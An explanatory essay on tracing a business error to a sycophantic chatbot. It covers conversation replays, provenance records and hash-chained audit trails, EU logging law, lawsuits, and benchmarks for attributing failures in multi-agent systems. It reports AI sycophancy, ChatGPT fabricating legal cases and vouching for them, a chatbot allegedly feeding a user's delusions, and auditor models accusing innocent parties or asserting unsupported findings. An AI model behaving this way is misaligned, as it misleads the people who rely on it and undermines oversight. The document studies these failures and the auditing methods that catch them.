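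Replays take more effort than having an expert or another model read the transcript, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a reader of a finished transcript can't tell a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. Shah cites a 2025 benchmark on which the best model judges identified the step responsible for an agent's failure only about 14% of the time.

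Step 3 is needed even though the firm already has the original answer, because a single answer gives no rate and the restored conversation may not match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether restored copies match the original run, using a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They saved it at 24 points and continued from each saved copy. The copies behaved differently from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. Copies of the same point always agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed these mismatches. The saved files had left out the position of the random number generator, and restoring it removed every mismatch.

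None of those mismatches changed the final result, so an imperfect restoration doesn't always invalidate a replay. Imperfect restoration is also hard to avoid with a commercial chatbot because, as Shah explains, the answers can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Li and colleagues used that setting when they removed single replies from failed conversations. They repeated 60 of the removals that had made the most difference, and only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. One replay with each wording would therefore be very weak evidence.

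### Neutral compared with what?

Changing only the opinion is hard because there are many neutral ways to ask about a fall in sales. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. The models could reply only yes or no, and some prompts ended in "right?", as the manager's did.

| Neutral question | Agreed with neutral question | Agreed when user said "right?" |
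|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% |
| The same, with both names listed | 31% | 29% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% |

On average, the models agreed less when the user added a tag question to seek agreement. The size of the drop depended on which neutral question Parikh used for comparison, and for some models that choice also determined whether agreement rose or fell. But when the user stated a preference without the tag ("I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?"), agreement rose by 24 points on average and increased in 105 of the 106 models.

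Choosing between cat names is very different from explaining falling sales, and a yes-or-no answer can't leave out a column of data as an explanation can. But the firm could plausibly replace "The price rise did it, right?" with "Did the price rise do it?", find no difference, and wrongly conclude that the manager's wording had no effect. It should try several neutral versions and report the results of them all. At least one shouldn't mention prices, although "What changed that week?" changes the question as well as removing the manager's opinion.

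Bhalla and Gligorić call sycophancy "at its core, a counterfactual phenomenon" and avoid the choice by testing opposite opinions. For the firm, the opposite opinion would be "I don't think the price rise did it." This is a cleaner test of whether the user's opinion matters, but the Shapley calculation needs a figure for a user without an opinion, which this test doesn't provide.

A further version could attribute the manager's opinion to somebody else. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, did this with factual questions, half of which the model had first answered incorrectly. The suggested answer was always the opposite of the model's own, so it was right half the time. Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a more credible source, such as a textbook. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78%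 and 98%, respectively. In a separate test with wrong suggestions, telling the models that only a private grader would see the answer made little difference.

If the firm's model blamed prices just as often when the theory came from "a consultant", its fault would be giving too much weight to unsupported claims in general rather than flattering the manager. The 51 points would not change, but the developer would have a different fault to correct. If the consultant had offered good evidence, following that evidence might not have been a fault.

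The firm could also test both wordings on a less sycophantic model. That would fill a table like the one with the four invented risks, and the Shapley value would divide the result in the same way. The table would show the chance of a misleading answer. To estimate the chance of a wrong decision, the firm would also have to know what the manager and the director would have done with a better answer.

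### The user can't be rerun

Nobody can return the manager to that morning's state of mind and try a different reply. This matters less in a single exchange, because the manager wrote the first message before the model had replied. In a longer conversation, the manager and the model influence each other. The methods of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and of Qi and colleagues don't allow such feedback loops, because their causal models require an order in which nothing affects anything earlier.

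The solution is to unroll the conversation, treating the belief before and after each answer as separate things:

belief₀ → message₁ → answer₁ → belief₁ → message₂ → answer₂ → …

Each answer also depends directly on all the earlier messages and answers, but every arrow now points forward in time. An investigator can replay any step from a message to an answer, but not the steps from an answer to a belief and from that belief to the next message, because those happened in the manager's mind.

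Suppose the firm replaces the manager's first message with a neutral one and replays the manager's later messages as recorded. The model may now mention the failed payments in its first answer, but the manager's next message is still "How much would we win back if we returned to the old prices?" A real manager who had just read about the failed payments might never have asked that. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their own replays also leave out any change in what users would have written later.

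Replaying one answer at a time, with everything before it kept as recorded, is safer. This measures how the latest message affected the latest answer. But the model partly shaped the manager's second message, so attributing that message's whole effect to the manager would hide some of the model's contribution. Statistical estimates from chat logs do include the user's reactions, but they can't establish cause.

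To find the decisive step in an agent's run, Shah picks the latest step at which a fresh attempt still makes a measurable difference, because rerunning an early step also reruns everything after it and can make an irrelevant step appear to matter. This rule works for agents because the software can rerun every later step, which isn't possible when a person writes every other message. A conversation may also have no single decisive step. Li and colleagues improved some failed conversations by removing a single reply, and in about two-thirds of those, there was more than one reply whose removal helped.

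An investigator could have another model play the manager, but the result would depend on how easily that model changes its answers. The best evidence about real users comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different chatbots, such as the one in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. These experiments can measure a chat's average effect on decisions, but not whether one particular person would have decided differently. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* gives no reason to think the invented jump to 40% is typical. The experimenters could measure the effect on opposing views only because they had asked everyone which way they were leaning before the chat, a question nobody at the firm had asked the manager.

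## What must a record contain, and who has to keep one?

The firm can't recover what the manager thought on the morning of the chat, but it could have saved most of the other evidence as it arose. It would have needed a provenance record, which shows how the memo came about, and an audit trail, which is a time-ordered record of events and decisions that exposes later changes. The audit trail alone might show that the director approved a memo on Thursday, but not which answers the memo came from. Without the audit trail, though, the firm couldn't rule out that somebody had edited the chat after sales failed to recover.

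### What the firm would have to save

| What the firm saves | In the example | What it could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's belief before the chat | "Probably the price rise, 70% sure" | Whether the chat created the belief or strengthened it |
| Every message, word for word | "The price rise did it, right?" | Who first blamed prices, and how leading the question was |
| The exact version of each file | The spreadsheet, with the checkout column | Whether the model had the evidence it left out |
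| The model's version and settings | The dated version, the randomness setting | Which model to rerun or compare with others |
| Hidden instructions and stored memory | A note that the manager "likes decisive answers" | Whether something the manager never typed affected the answer |
| What the model opened, and what it could have opened | Orders and prices opened, checkout column not | Whether it overlooked the column or saw it and left it out |
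| Every answer, including discarded ones | Two replies and a draft memo | Whether the manager passed over a better answer |
| Changes between the draft and the final memo | One sentence cut, none added | Who wrote the words the director read |
| The approval | The director's name, the date, the reason, what the director had read | Who decided, and on what evidence |

A product name doesn't identify a model, because the developer can change the model behind the name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. The firm can't run a proper replay test unless its record gives the exact version. Even with a perfect record, it can't run that test if the developer has withdrawn the version.

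The chat window doesn't show the manager the hidden instructions, so only the company that runs the assistant can save them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a stored profile of the user can make a model more agreeable. An investigator who had only the visible chat could easily attribute that effect to the manager's wording.

How much a record can show about unused evidence depends on how the assistant reads files. Some assistants write a small program to analyse a spreadsheet, and its code shows which columns it loaded. Others put the whole spreadsheet into the model's input. In that case, the model received the checkout column, but no ordinary log can show whether the column affected the answer. The influence of the model's training is even less visible. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models can't currently trace an answer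 back to the training data behind it. If the model blamed prices because it had learned from thousands of business articles that price rises drive customers away, the firm's record wouldn't identify those articles.

The director has to write down the reason for the approval when giving it. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, cite research on microscopes in which the instruments' logs did not fully show why the operators had made their decisions. The privacy association IAPP says companies tend to offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight of AI, when they need to show a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, and a record of what happened when the system went wrong.

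### Linking the entries

PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, provides a vocabulary for connecting such entries. An entity is a thing, such as a spreadsheet, a message or a memo. An activity is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity. In these terms, the firm's bad decision looks like this:

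| Activity | Entities it used | Entity it produced | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | The spreadsheet | The first message | The manager |
| Answering | The message, the spreadsheet, the hidden instructions | The first answer | The model, on behalf of the company that runs it |
| Drafting | The whole chat so far, the spreadsheet | The draft memo | The model, on behalf of the same company |
| Editing | The draft memo | The final memo | The manager |
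| Deciding | The final memo | The order to restore the old prices | The director |

An investigator can start at the last row and work up from the order to the memo, then to the draft, and so on to the manager's first message. The table also shows that the director never used the spreadsheet.

But it doesn't reveal the missing column. The model used the spreadsheet, which included the checkout column, so nothing looks wrong at this level of detail. If the firm made each column a separate entity, the orders column would be linked to the answer and the checkout column wouldn't. But a real spreadsheet might have 40 unlinked columns, and PROV has no way to mark the one that mattered. A link also shows only that an activity used something, not that it affected the result.

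PROV wasn't designed for conversations either. Bousmah (2026) notes in *LLMography* that such general schemes don't specify how to represent corrections, rejected suggestions or changes to a prompt over several attempts, so whoever builds the record has to add a way to represent them.

### Exposing later changes

The usual way to expose tampering is a chain of hashes. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. With SHA-256, a widely used one, the code has 64 characters. The same text always gives the same code, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. In a chain, each entry's hash covers both its own text and the hash of the entry before it:

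hash₂ = SHA-256(entry₂ together with hash₁)

Here are three entries from the firm's record, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager: "The price rise did it, right?" | (start) | 3f9a |
| 2 | Model: agrees and cites two figures | 3f9a | b207 |
| 3 | Director: approves the old prices | b207 | 61ce |

Suppose the manager later changes the first entry to "What caused the fall in sales?" Anyone who recalculates its hash gets, say, d84c, which doesn't match the stored 3f9a. The manager could store d84c instead, but the second entry still lists 3f9a as the previous hash. Correcting that changes the second entry's hash, which then doesn't match the one listed in the third entry, and so on, so the manager would have to rebuild every later entry to hide one edit.

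*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) acknowledges that someone who controls the storage can rebuild the chain. The firm can make this detectable by keeping a copy of the latest hash somewhere it can't alter it, such as with a timestamping service or an outside accountant. A rebuilt chain would end in something other than 61ce. The outside copy also protects the end of the record. If somebody deleted the director's approval, the two remaining entries would still match each other, and only a person who knew that the chain should end in 61ce would notice.

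Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted or inserted entries in 2,000 trials of an open-source tool built this way, and the tool detected the change every time. The method's design almost guarantees that result, so the trials mainly confirm that the software works. The tool is also fast, taking about 22 millionths of a second to record an entry and 1.2 seconds to check a chain of 100,000 entries.

A hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones. If the manager had typed "Asked the model what caused the fall" as a summary of the chat, the chain would have preserved that misleading sentence. Nakrani's guarantee holds only if the entries were recorded honestly in the first place, which is a good reason to have software capture the messages automatically.

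### The human side of four record systems

Several researchers have designed records of this kind in 2026, and they differ most in how much they save about the user.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an audit trail for organisations that build or run AI systems. The trail covers a model's whole life, from training data to deployment. It records human decisions as separate events, each with an owner, a reason and a scope. These decisions can be approvals, waivers of a normal safeguard, or formal statements, such as that testing is complete. In one example, a bank's chatbot has recommended an unsuitable mortgage. The trail would show which version was running, with which instructions, and who had authorised it. The bank would still have to analyse other logs and interview staff to learn why that customer got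 that advice.

Nakrani's AuditWeave traces a single conclusion back to the evidence for it. It records six types of event: sources, retrievals of material from those sources, data transformations, model outputs, decisions, and human sign-offs. The firm's error would look legitimate in this format, because the record would link the spreadsheet to the model's output, the output to the decision, and the decision to the director's signature, and every hash would be valid.

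In Bousmah's LLMography, a model reads the transcript of a chat, scores it out of 100 for qualities such as how far the human directed the work and how traceable the result is, and gives it an overall label. In a trial with 19 engineering students' conversations, the average score for human direction was 86.8. Nobody compared the scores with human judgements, and some look odd. One single-turn conversation scored 100 for human direction and 0 for traceability, yet it was labelled "minimal AI assistance" even though the scheme has another label for insufficient traceability.

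The idea behind the direction score also suits students better than it suits the firm. Giving the model clear direction is a sign of real work by a student, but the manager's very clear direction was part of the problem.

*Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (Taufer, Ng and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that saves the most about the user. Its assistant is built into a programming notebook, a document in which people write and run code piece by piece. With each request, the software saves the user's current code, its output and any error message, then the assistant's answer and the user's feedback on it. The notebook itself shows how far the user's code ran.

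The trial covered 35 students and four assignments, or 140 combinations of student and assignment. In 37 of these, the student was supposed to use the assistant but never did, so the chat log is empty. The notebooks showed which students were doing well on their own and which were stuck and hadn't asked for help. An unedited memo is ambiguous in much the same way as an empty chat log, because the manager may have checked every line or none. The notebooks are limited too, because success was measured by whether the code ran without an error, and code that runs can still give a wrong answer.

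| | The user's request | The situation before it | What the user did with the answer | Who approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ojewale and colleagues | Mostly hashes and technical details | The system's settings, not the user's work | Recommended, but not in their demonstration | Yes, with reasons |
| Nakrani | The prompt | Source files | No | A sign-off |
| Bousmah | Full text | Only what the user typed | Corrections made in the chat | Only if it appears in the chat |
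| Taufer and colleagues | Full text | Code, output and errors | Feedback and later work | No |

The firm would need parts of several of these, and it would also have to keep the links between entries. Luthra and colleagues saved every message while a scientist and a team of AI agents ran X-ray experiments over more than 50 hours. They used a model to reconstruct who had proposed, decided and corrected what. Depending on the experiment, 59% to 68% of error corrections involved more than one participant, and about half of all decisions drew on someone else's input. For each correction, they linked the mistaken claim, the message identifying the error and the message reporting the fix. A record with a single "author" for each decision would have lost most of this information.

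### Asking the user first

None of the four systems records what the user believed before the chat. Taufer and colleagues come closest, because they treat each exchange as a step from one state to the next:

Sᵢ → Sᵢ₊₁, by way of (Rᵢ, Aᵢ, Fᵢ)

Here R is the user's request, A is the AI's answer, F is the user's assessment of the answer, and S is the state of the work before and after. This resembles the unrolled chain of beliefs, messages and answers, but S describes what is on the user's screen, not what is in the user's mind. An error message on the screen is a good clue to why a student asked for help, but a sales spreadsheet doesn't show that the manager already blamed the price rise. Taufer and colleagues say that their categories describe the assistant's observable role, not the user's intent.

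The manager's first message reveals a leaning because it names the price rise. A more cautious manager with the same belief might have asked, "Did the price rise affect sales?" Neither message shows how sure the manager was.

The only direct way to find out what the manager believed before the chat, and how firmly, is to ask. Before the chat opens, the software could ask "What do you think the answer is?" and "How sure are you, from 0 to 100?" It could ask again before the manager sends the memo. Batista and Griffiths measured their participants' confidence in much this way. If the manager's confidence rose from 70 to 95, the firm would have some evidence that the chat had strengthened the belief, though a manager who had spent the same half hour thinking alone might also have become surer.

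The software would have to keep these answers out of the model's input, or the record could create the bias it was meant to detect. The question may also change the manager's thinking. Writing down "the price rise" could make the idea harder to abandon, while a request for a second possible cause might have led the manager to look at the checkout right away. People who expect an investigation may also not answer candidly. It seems sensible to ask only before decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences, because people who have to answer before every minor chat will soon type anything to dismiss the question.

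### Marking who wrote what

Some tools build part of the record while a person writes. In 2024, the writing-software company Grammarly launched Authorship, a tool that tracks which passages the writer typed, pasted in or generated with AI. HaLLMark, a research tool that Naimul Hoque and colleagues presented the same year, highlights the AI's contributions to a document and keeps the prompts that produced them.

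Marks like these would help with the problem that Zindulka and colleagues found, that people forget which ideas came from a chatbot. But they would solve only part of it, because software can track words much more easily than ideas. The firm's memo would appear as the AI's work even though the manager supplied its central claim. If the manager had instead retyped an explanation that the model generated, it could appear as human work.

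There is little evidence that such tools change what people do. The 13 creative writers who tried HaLLMark reported that it helped them keep a sense of control and ownership over their text, but the group was small, and feeling ownership of a text is different from checking its facts. Ojewale and colleagues list the effect of audits on behaviour as a question for future field experiments. A manager who saw an entire memo highlighted as AI text might reread it more carefully, or might just reword it until the highlighting disappeared.

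### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the current text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must keep the logs for at least six months, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both duties cover only logs that the party controls, and data protection law can change the period.

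None of these duties has started. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. It did not change the wording of the three articles. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the duties would have begun. Systems already on the market when the duties start will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

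An ordinary chatbot's risk category depends on the purpose its provider intends, so it isn't high-risk just because someone might use it for something important. Explaining a fall in a shop's sales isn't among the uses in Annex III, so these rules wouldn't have required anyone to keep a log of the manager's chat, even after 2027. A firm that turned the same chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants could become responsible for the provider's duties.

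General-purpose chatbots are a harder case. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as the law firm Paul, Weiss describes them, the provider of such a system should either exclude high-risk uses consistently in its technical documents, marketing and contracts or meet the high-risk duties. Another firm, Freshfields, says a sentence in the terms of service isn't enough. PLMJ's *Classification of high risk AI systems* adds that the guidelines aren't legally binding, though the authorities will certainly take them into account.

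Even a high-risk system's log might not contain what someone investigating the firm's error would want. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Their logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the article only describes what the log should help with, such as detecting risks and monitoring how the system operates. It doesn't expressly require the log to record the user's exact words or what the user believed.

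### Logs in court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The judge's opinion quotes the chat. ChatGPT's first reply discussed the law without citing any cases. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, then asked for cases that supported his client's position, and ChatGPT made some up. It told him that one of them was real when he asked, and when he asked whether the others were fake, it said he could find them in reputable legal databases.

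The log shows where the false cases came from. It also shows a user looking only for support and then asking the source of a claim to confirm it. But fault didn't depend on the log, because lawyers have a duty to check what they file, whoever wrote it. The judge was particularly critical of the lawyers for continuing to defend the cases after the other side reported that it couldn't find them. The opinion implies that the lawyers would have fared much better if they had admitted the problem promptly.

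The plaintiff in a more recent suit didn't have the full log. In August 2025, a Connecticut man killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams. Her estate sued OpenAI that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid delusions about her. He had posted videos of some of his chats online, but they contain only what he chose to show, and according to the complaint OpenAI declined to give the estate the complete history. The full log could show whether he or ChatGPT first voiced each suspicion and whether ChatGPT ever disputed it, which would help establish how much ChatGPT contributed to his delusions.

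In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive should make such evidence easier to get. It treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a claimant makes a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the harm. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

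The directive wouldn't help the firm, because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost personal data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so someone whose delusions a chatbot had made worse might have a claim. The company behind the chatbot could reply that a one-sided answer is information, which the directive doesn't count as a product. Courts haven't settled this. They can also reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, so a user's own messages may count against them.

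The rules may also give companies mixed incentives about what to keep. A company can disclose only the evidence it has, so one that routinely deletes chats may have little to hand over, but it may also have deleted its best defence. Claimants generally have three years to sue after they learn of the harm, its cause and who is responsible, which is much longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs.

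### The privacy cost

A full record of the firm's small decision would contain the manager's half-formed guesses, a rating of the manager's confidence, the assistant's stored notes about the manager and perhaps customers' payment details. Ojewale and colleagues warn that such logs shouldn't become an excuse for monitoring workers. They recommend favoring technical details over raw text, removing personal information, and logging who reads the logs. Bousmah recommends informed consent and automatic redaction, and told the students in the trial that it wasn't meant to punish anyone.

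These safeguards can remove the evidence an investigator needs. Technical details alone would show that the manager had exchanged a few messages with a certain model on a certain morning, but not that the first one ended in "right?" A hash can prove that a saved copy of a message is genuine, but it doesn't preserve the wording if nobody saved a copy. It also isn't completely private, because someone who guesses the wording of a short message can confirm it by hashing the guess and comparing the codes. Adding a secret random string to each message before hashing it prevents this.

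A reasonable compromise is to put only hashes in the permanent trail and store the text separately, with a deletion date and access limited to a few people. The firm can then delete the text without breaking the chain of hashes. Six months would have been long enough here, since someone noticed the failing payments after one month. An error in a hiring decision or a medical note might not become visible for years, so there is a stronger case for keeping those texts longer.

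However, users can't always rely on a deletion date. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete, because they might be evidence in a copyright suit by *The New York Times* and other publishers. The duty to preserve new chats ended that September, but during those months millions of people uninvolved in the suit couldn't fully erase their chats.

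A firm that keeps every chat may also end up with a worse record. If managers know that their superiors can read every naive question, some will ask those questions from a private account, and the firm will have the resulting memo but not the chat behind it. Managers would have less reason to do this if the firm kept full records only for important decisions and opened them only when something had gone wrong.

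## Do records let an investigator find the source of an error?

Even if the firm had saved the chat, the spreadsheet, the draft memo and the director's approval, an investigator would still have to read them all and decide where the mistake came from. To test how well anyone can do this, researchers need failures whose source they already know. Most tests so far use teams of AI agents that divide a task and pass messages to one another, much as the manager, the model and the director did.

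Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 such teams. For each log, three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. Language models, mainly GPT-4o, then tried to identify both. At best, they named the right agent in 53.5% of failures and the right step in 14.2%.

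These two figures come from different methods. Reading the whole log at once worked best for naming the agent, while reading one step at a time and stopping at the first apparent mistake worked best for naming the step. Random choice would have named the right agent about 21% of the time and the right step about 12%, so the models did better than chance on the agent but only barely on the step. In the longest logs, those with 93 steps or more, they hardly ever found the step.

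The three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried were better at spotting patterns. Across the 58 logs from one team, all three identified the agent that was most often at fault. A company can therefore use a much less accurate method to learn what usually goes wrong than it would need to explain an error in a single memo.

### Reading less, and recording more

The best overall result on those 184 logs comes from *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Their software learns what normal steps look like from successful runs. It then picks out the most unusual fifth of the steps in a failed run and passes only those and the steps next to them to a language model. The best combination of filter and language model named the right agent in 72.3% of failures and the right step in 50.0%. GPT-5 found the right step in 16.3% of failures when it read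 whole logs and in 29.9% when it read filtered ones.

The original logs also left out the instructions and messages each agent had received, and recorded only what it wrote. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that a developer could not reliably locate the failure in at least 21% of these logs. They therefore collected 220 new failures with full records and gave the records to a model that could search them.

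| What the model could use | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the agents wrote | 54% | 17% |
| The full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The full record, plus reruns from suspected steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Chen and colleagues report that full records raised the rate at which a model found the decisive step from 17% to 30%, a relative increase of 76%. Reruns added another 3 points. The model still missed the step two times out of three, even though it also had the correct answer to each task. Without the answers or reruns, it found the step 26.1% of the time.

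These gains don't contradict the gains from filtering. Filtering helps because a model that reads everything can miss the important step among the others, but a filter can't restore an instruction that nobody saved.

### Planted errors are easier to find

Experts can be wrong about where a failure began, so some researchers plant an error at a known step. The programs that Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, and Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained to find faulty steps do extremely well on these:

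| | Planted errors found | Natural failures located |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 91.4% | 27.0% to 45.4% |
| Duan and colleagues | 90.9% | 27.1% |

Part of the gap may come from training, because far more planted errors than natural ones are available to learn from. Duan and colleagues had 6,257 planted errors, compared with 218 natural failures in the set that their 27.1% result comes from.

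A more worrying explanation is that the wording of planted errors reveals them. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) describes an agent that says a book is ready to put in its place. This is a mistake only because an earlier step shows that the agent never found the book, so recognising it should require comparing the two steps. Yet a simple program that looked at the words of one step at a time found 95% to 100% of the planted errors in two agent systems. GPT-4.1, which could read the whole record, found 58.8% in the one system where it was tested.

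On a set containing both kinds of failure, a similar program found 65.7% of the planted errors but 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The planted and natural failures mostly came from different kinds of task, which explains some of the difference in scores. Still, a score above 90% on planted errors is little reason to trust a method to find the error in the firm's chat, where the misleading answer reads like good advice.

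In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) study a setting closer to a conversation between a user and a model. Their agent serves simulated customers of an airline and a shop, and a run succeeds only if the agent leaves the database in the right state. They searched each of 596 failed runs for the first database change that made success impossible, and found such a change in only 66.

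In most of the other runs, the agent stopped too early and handed the task back. No single step ruins such a run, so by convention the label marks where the agent gave up, usually at or near the end. Always choosing the last step, without reading anything, is therefore right 67% to 96% of the time, depending on the data.

The model's failure at the firm was also an omission. It could have mentioned the checkout in its first answer, its second or the memo, and doing so in any of them might have prevented the wrong decision. An investigator who had to name one faulty message would also have to choose it by convention.

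### The answer key depends on a rule

The tests also use different rules for identifying the true source of an error. When one agent gives another an instruction, *CoLFA* (2026) treats the instruction as the source if it already contained the decisive error. It treats the recipient's step as the source if the recipient departed from the instruction or added a new decisive error.

By that rule, the firm's error began with the manager, whose first message already blamed the price rise. Chen and colleagues use another rule. If a later agent has the job of catching mistakes and misses one, they treat the missed check as the source, because until then the system could still have recovered. If the director's job includes checking memos, an investigator using this rule would trace the error to the director from the same record. Both rules are reasonable. An investigator can use the first to find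 where the error entered and the second to find where the firm lost its last chance to stop it.

People find the labelling hard even when they agree on a rule. The three experts who labelled the original 184 logs spent 84 hours on them and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Before discussing the cases, Chen and colleagues' annotators had agreement scores of 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may therefore be defensible readings of the log.

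### When the auditor reads somebody's conclusion

An investigator often has to work from people's reports of what happened. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, tested what this does to an auditor, using a simulated supply chain:

1. Six agents handle the same goods in turn, from certifying the raw material to receiving the product at a shop. In different versions of the test, they work for one, three or six fictional companies.
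2. Arslan plants one defect at one of the first five stages. It is either a quantity that contradicts an earlier figure or a missing document.
3. Each agent files a report that says whether it noticed a problem and, if so, at which stage it thinks the problem began.
4. A different model, the auditor, names the stage where the defect entered. It reads either the agents' reports, together with the initial paperwork, or the raw documents from every stage.

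Arslan ran this with two different models as the agents. Guessing among the five stages would be right 20% of the time.

| Agents | Cases | Auditor right, from reports | Auditor right, from documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | All | 26.0% | 63.9% |
| | No agent named the true origin | 4.1% | 60.3% |
| | An agent named it | 70.5% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | All | 63.2% | 63.3% |
| | No agent named the true origin | 8.7% | 69.4% |
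| | An agent named it | 80.6% | 69.1% |

When no agent had named the true origin, the auditor did far worse with the reports than it would have by guessing. A lack of information would only have lowered its accuracy towards the 20% expected from guessing, so the reports must have led it to the wrong stage. GPT-4.1 mini's suggestions were especially poor. When a document was missing, its agents named the first stage as the origin 95% of the time, wherever the defect was.

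Arslan then deleted the "Suspected origin" clause, which gave a stage, from each report and left the observations unchanged. With GPT-4.1 mini as the agents, the auditor's accuracy rose by 41.2 points, to 45.2%, in cases where all the agents had been wrong, but fell by 14.7 points, to 55.7%, in cases where one agent had been right.

So it isn't always better to hide the agents' conclusions. If w is the share of cases in which the agents all miss the true origin, hiding their conclusions helps overall when

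41.2 × w > 14.7 × (1 − w),

that is, when w is above about 26%. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agents, the gain was 26.7 points and the loss 9.0, which puts the threshold at about 25%. Those agents missed the origin in roughly 27% of cases, so the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out, and the auditor's overall accuracy hardly changed.

Arslan points out that this resembles anchoring, since the suggested stage swayed the auditor's judgement as the price rise swayed the director's. A more capable auditor had the same trouble. When GPT-4.1 mini's agents were wrong, GPT-5 found the origin of the error 5.0% of the time with their conclusions visible and 28.1% of the time with them hidden. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure rose from 13.5% to 52.5%. In a second simulation, about companies that build and release software, hiding wrong conclusions raised accuracy by 48 to 61 points, and hiding right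 ones did not clearly lower it.

The wording of Arslan's instructions also affected the auditor's answers. The first version stated that somebody had introduced a defect. When there was no defect, and no agent had reported one, the auditor still accepted this statement in 62.3% of cases with one set of agents and 83.3% with the other. With neutral instructions, it made no accusations in 7,996 such cases. Neutral instructions also raised its accuracy on real defects from 26.0% to 38.2% for GPT-4.1 mini's agents, though not for Claude's. An investigator who asks a model a leading question, such as "The chatbot misled our manager, right?", repeats the manager's mistake and may get a false accusation.

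Even with neutral wording, the auditor often failed to catch false alarms, though it almost never started a false accusation itself. When an agent reported a defect that didn't exist, the auditor went on to name an innocent party in 34.4% of cases with GPT-4.1 mini's agents and 62.6% with Claude's.

The firm's memo and the manager's account are reports of this kind because each contains a conclusion. It would be safer for the auditor to form a view from the spreadsheet and the chat before reading either report. Even the chat isn't neutral, since the model's answers in it give the price rise as the cause. Arslan's work can't show how much this precaution would help a human investigator, because the supply chain was artificial and all the auditors were models. Arslan also describes the deletion test as exploratory because it wasn't part of the original plan.

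### A correct guess is not a finding

An investigator may also be tempted to fill in information missing from the records. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave two models the logs of an agent that carries out tasks in a simulated bank. In one case, the agent reads a bill, sends money to the account number on it, and gives the number's source as "in-3". The log shows that the account number appears in the bill. But it doesn't show whether "in-3" refers to the bill, because Yun and colleagues had left out the table that links each label to a document.

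In 28 of the 64 cases, nobody could tell without the table which document the agent had cited, so the right answer was that the evidence didn't show it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still made a definite claim in 26 of those 28 cases, and 22 of its claims were correct according to the complete record. GPT-5.6 Luna made 21 such claims, of which 12 were correct.

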